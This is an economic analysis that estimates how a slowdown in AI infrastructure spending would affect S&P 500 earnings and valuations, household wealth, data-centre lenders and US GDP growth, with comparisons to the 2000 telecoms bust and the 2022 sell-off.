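1. Earnings of $460 in 2028 after growth of 11 percent imply about $414 in 2027. Growth of 18 percent in that year implies about $351 in 2026.
2. The companies that benefit from AI capital spending, mainly chipmakers, should produce about half of the index's earnings growth in both 2026 and 2027, according to Goldman Sachs. That is 15 of the 30 percentage points in 2026 and 9 of the 18 in 2027.
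3. Analysts expect these companies' earnings to rise by 106 percent in 2026. To add 15 points at that rate, they must have started the year with about 14 percent of the index's earnings. They would finish it with about 22 percent.
4. If these companies earned no more in 2027 than in 2026, the index would lose their 9 points of growth. If their earnings fell by 30 percent, it would lose almost 7 points more.

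| AI suppliers' earnings in 2027 | Growth in index earnings | Index earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Grow as Goldman expects | 18% | $414 |
| No growth | 9% | $383 |
| Fall 30% | 2% | $359 |
| Fall 50% | −2% | $343 |

If suppliers' profits stopped growing, the index's earnings would still rise by 9 percent, close to the growth in a normal year, but they would be about 8 percent lower than Goldman expects. Suppliers would have to lose around 40 percent of their profits before the index's earnings stopped growing.

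The estimate assumes that all other companies would keep growing at the rate Goldman forecast, which is optimistic. Companies outside AI infrastructure were doing well in mid-2026. Second-quarter earnings at the median S&P 500 company outside the energy sector were up 14 percent from a year earlier, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026). But if Cembalest is right that hyperscalers' money has been reaching other sectors, a slowdown would end some of that growth too.

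### What if all 42 companies' profits fell?

Cembalest's basket is broader than Goldman's group of suppliers because it includes the hyperscalers and companies such as Apple. Based on his January table, the 42 companies earned about 34 percent of the index's profits and made up about 53 percent of its value in December 2025. If other companies' profits and share prices did not change, a 20 percent fall in the 42 companies' profits would reduce the index's profits by about 7 percent, and a 30 percent fall in their share prices would lower the index by about 16 percent.

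Treating 65 to 80 percent as the basket's share of all profits, rather than of profit growth, would give a fall of 13 to 16 percent in the index's earnings, about twice the correct figure. The error is smaller for share prices because the basket's share of the index's value, about half, is closer to its 78 percent share of the gain since ChatGPT. Using 78 percent would give a fall of 23 percent instead of 16.

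The figures for the basket's share of the index total are a year old. Its profits have probably grown faster than those of the rest of the index since then. If the basket now earns 40 percent of the total, the fall in index earnings would be 8 percent.

Other companies would not stand still, however. The next table shows how much depends on them.

| Change at the other companies | Index earnings if the basket's earnings fall 20% | Index value if the basket's shares fall 30% |
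|---|---|---|
| Rise 10% | about 0 | −11% |
| No change | −7% | −16% |
| Fall 10% | −13% | −21% |
| Fall 20% | −20% | −25% |

A 10 percent fall in profits at the other companies would reduce the index's total profits almost as much as a 20 percent fall at the 42 AI companies, because the others still earn about two thirds of the total. A slowdown confined to AI would therefore hurt shareholders mainly through lower share prices, while a recession would reduce profits far more.

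### Share prices would move first

Stock prices can fall before AI spending slows. The index entered its November correction while spending was still rising, and Goldman thinks the fall reflects uncertainty about earnings in 2028 and later, according to 中金在线's *高盛：2028年盈利担忧正在压制估值* (2026).

Return on equity is a company's yearly profit as a percentage of the money shareholders have invested in it. In June 2026 it was a record 22 percent for the S&P 500, and investors paid 21 times expected earnings, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *The AI Capex Boom's Hidden Tax on S&P 500 Profitability*. Goldman's strategists now think 17 times earnings would be reasonable if return on equity fell back to its ten-year average. If earnings stayed the same, a drop from 21 to 17 times earnings would lower share prices by 19 percent.

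Much of that drop may already have happened. At 10 percent below its October record, the index would stand at about 7,040, or 17 times the $414 per share that Goldman expects companies to earn in 2027. If investors kept paying 17 times earnings but came to expect only $383 per share, the index would fall to about 6,500. That would be 17 percent below the record, a painful loss but far smaller than the crash of 2000.

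In September 2025 Goldman considered a much worse case, where hyperscalers cut their capital spending back to its 2022 level. Fortune (2025) reported that S&P 500 companies would then lose 30 percent of the $1 trillion in sales growth the bank expected for 2026. The price investors pay for each dollar of earnings could fall by up to 20 percent, according to *When AI’s ‘inevitable slowdown’ comes it could tank S&P 500’s valuation multiple* (Edwards, 2025).

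The same cut would now do much more damage. The four largest hyperscalers spent roughly $150 billion in 2022, so returning to that level from $740 billion would cut spending by almost $600 billion, twice the $300 billion of sales in Goldman's case. Such a cut is also hard to imagine without a financial crisis, because the companies have already contracted to buy so much.

### Household spending

People who own shares tend to spend more when prices rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. In October 2025, JPMorgan estimated that a 10 percent fall in the 30 stocks in its AI group would reduce US household wealth by $2.7 trillion and yearly spending by $95 billion, or about 3.5 cents for each dollar lost.

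The $2.7 trillion estimate of lost wealth is probably somewhat too high. It was about a tenth of the 30 companies' total market value at the time, as if US households owned all their shares, but foreign investors own nearly a fifth of US shares.

Goldman's more recent estimate is that rising AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of US consumer spending over the past year, or 0.25 percent of economic output, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Americans spend roughly $22 trillion a year, so 0.4 percent is about $90 billion. By these two estimates, a 10 percent fall in AI shares would cancel about a year of that added spending.

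A 30 percent fall in AI shares would remove $8.1 trillion of wealth. At JPMorgan's rate for how much spending falls when wealth does, that would cut consumer spending by $285 billion a year, or about 1.3 percent. AI shares have risen since October 2025, so the same percentage fall would now remove more wealth.

Households would probably cut back gradually, since they tend to react over a year or two and some never counted on keeping their recent gains. The richest tenth of Americans own close to nine tenths of household-owned shares, so sellers of cars, holidays and expensive homes would feel the change before supermarkets did. In October, Goldman's Jan Hatzius expected the boost to fade slowly if shares did reasonably well and faster if AI shares kept falling, which they did in November.

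### Lenders, and who would gain

A slowdown would put developers with weaker tenants at risk, while lenders to the hyperscalers would be fairly safe. Suppose a developer borrows $850 million to build a $1 billion data centre, which is typical of recent projects. If its tenant fails and the building sells for only $750 million, the developer loses all $150 million it invested and the lenders lose $100 million. If Microsoft had signed the lease, the lenders would probably lose nothing, because Microsoft would keep paying rent even if it no longer needed the space.

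Falling share prices could worsen the slowdown by making it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money. If the two labs then ordered less computing power, cloud companies would need fewer chips, and share prices might fall again.

Slower spending could leave the hyperscalers with more cash. If they spent only $740 billion in 2027, the cash shortfall of roughly $200 billion that J.P. Morgan Global Research forecasts would become a surplus of about $160 billion. They would also need much less of the $400 billion in new debt that Goldman expects them to raise by 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Trillion-Dollar AI Capex* (2026). Their profits would recover more slowly than their cash, because depreciation on earlier purchases would continue.

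If AI companies slowed their spending, whether their shares rose would depend on the reason. If a shortage of electricity kept them from opening new data centres, customers would compete for the existing ones, and prices for computing power might rise. If customers did not want to pay for AI, the companies would also take in less cash.

Meta's shareholders have welcomed lower spending before. In February 2023 the company cut its capital spending forecast for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion and announced a large share buyback. Its shares rose 23 percent the next day.

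Other businesses could benefit too. Makers of phones and computers would pay less for memory, and factories would compete with fewer data-centre builders for electricians, transformers and power. Interest rates might also fall. Long-term rates in rich countries have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026, and Hatzius partly blames AI-related borrowing. Lichtenberg reports that Hatzius expects the rise to reduce economic output by a cumulative 0.6 percent if it lasts. A slowdown in AI spending would reverse only part of the rise, because large government deficits are another cause.

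### How much US growth comes from AI?

Estimates of how much AI spending contributes to US economic growth range from almost nothing to nearly half. Cembalest wrote in January that technology companies' capital spending had contributed 40 to 45 percent of growth over the previous three quarters, compared with less than 5 percent in the same period of 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed 39 percent of growth in 2025, and by October 2026 a common estimate was about a third. Hatzius argued early in 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

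The main reason for the gap is imports. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, counts only what a country produces. When a company buys $100 billion of servers for a US data centre, investment rises by $100 billion. If $70 billion of that pays for chips and other parts made in Taiwan and South Korea, statisticians subtract that amount as imports, and GDP rises by only $30 billion. The higher estimates count the whole investment. Cembalest noted in January that "the revolution will be imported", since the US had exempted much of the semiconductor industry's equipment from its new tariffs.

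Economists also define AI investment differently, with some including all software and research and others only computers and data centres. Hyperscalers' capital spending is a poor measure of US AI investment because some of it is unrelated to AI, some takes place abroad, and it leaves out private companies. Goldman Sachs corrected for these problems and estimated AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States.

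AI's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. If AI investment adds 1 percentage point and the economy grows 2.5 percent, AI accounts for 40 percent of growth. If the rest of the economy weakens and total growth drops to 1.25 percent, the same investment accounts for 80 percent.

Percentage points of growth are more useful than shares of growth for estimating the effect of a slowdown. The next table starts from Goldman's $581 billion and a US economy of about $32 trillion. The first row assumes US investment grows by 64 percent in 2027, the rate Goldman expects worldwide.

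| US AI investment in 2027 | Change | Effect on growth if nothing is imported | Effect if half is imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 64% | +$370 billion | +1.2 points | +0.6 points |
| No growth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 30% | −$174 billion | −0.5 points | −0.3 points |

If half of the equipment is imported, a 30 percent fall in investment would leave growth about 0.9 points lower than on Goldman's path. A 30 percent fall in AI shares could lower growth by another 0.9 points by reducing household spending, though over more than one year. Together they would remove most of the growth in an economy that usually expands by about 2 percent a year. Lower interest rates would reduce the damage, while failed loans and job losses would add to it.

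If AI investment stopped growing but didn't fall, the economy would lose about 0.6 points of growth. That would be noticeable but unlikely to cause a recession on its own. Even in Goldman's forecast, the boost to growth soon begins to shrink. In October, Hatzius expected the boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. In November, the bank expected the largest increase in AI investment relative to GDP in the first half of 2027.

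### The telecoms bust and the 2022 sell-off

After technology shares began falling in 2000, US telecoms companies cut their investment and the economy went into recession. Technology shares also fell in 2022, but the economy kept growing.

| | After the 2000 peak | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% in two and a half years | 25% in nine months |
| Fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index | 78% | 36% from its 2021 peak |
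| Investment | US telecoms spending fell by about half in three years | The four largest hyperscalers' spending was roughly flat in 2023 |
| US economy | Mild recession in 2001 | No recession |
| S&P 500 back at its old record | 2007 | January 2024 |

The telecoms companies had built far more than customers needed. In 2001 they were using only a few percent of the optical fibre they had laid, and many had borrowed heavily to lay it. When lenders stopped financing them, companies such as Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt. The AI build-out differs because customers are using new computing capacity almost as soon as it opens and the hyperscalers are very profitable. Cembalest also noted in January that the stock market relied less on young, unprofitable companies than in the dot-com years, although OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions.

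AI investors are worse off than fibre investors in one way, because their equipment ages faster. Fibre lasts for decades, so people who bought bankrupt networks cheaply could still use them when internet traffic caught up, but today's servers will be old by the early 2030s. This helps suppliers, because customers who still want computing power will have to buy new servers.

The hyperscalers' shares might hold up if AI spending slowed. Capital spending was flat in 2023, with Amazon and Meta cutting theirs and Microsoft increasing its own, yet shares in all three rose strongly. Nvidia also did well that year because its customers moved money from warehouses and ordinary servers to AI chips. Suppliers could not count on such a shift again, since AI now takes up most of their customers' capital budgets.

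Household spending also held up in 2022, rising by more than 2 percent after inflation even though Americans lost trillions of dollars on shares. Plentiful jobs and savings left over from the pandemic helped. The wealth effect can therefore be much weaker than estimated when people feel secure in their jobs.

For suppliers, the telecoms bust is the more worrying precedent. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that ran the internet, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. A year later its revenue fell 30 percent from one quarter to the next, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of parts and products it could not sell. Its shares lost almost 90 percent of their value. By 2005 Cisco's annual sales were higher than ever, but its shares did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.
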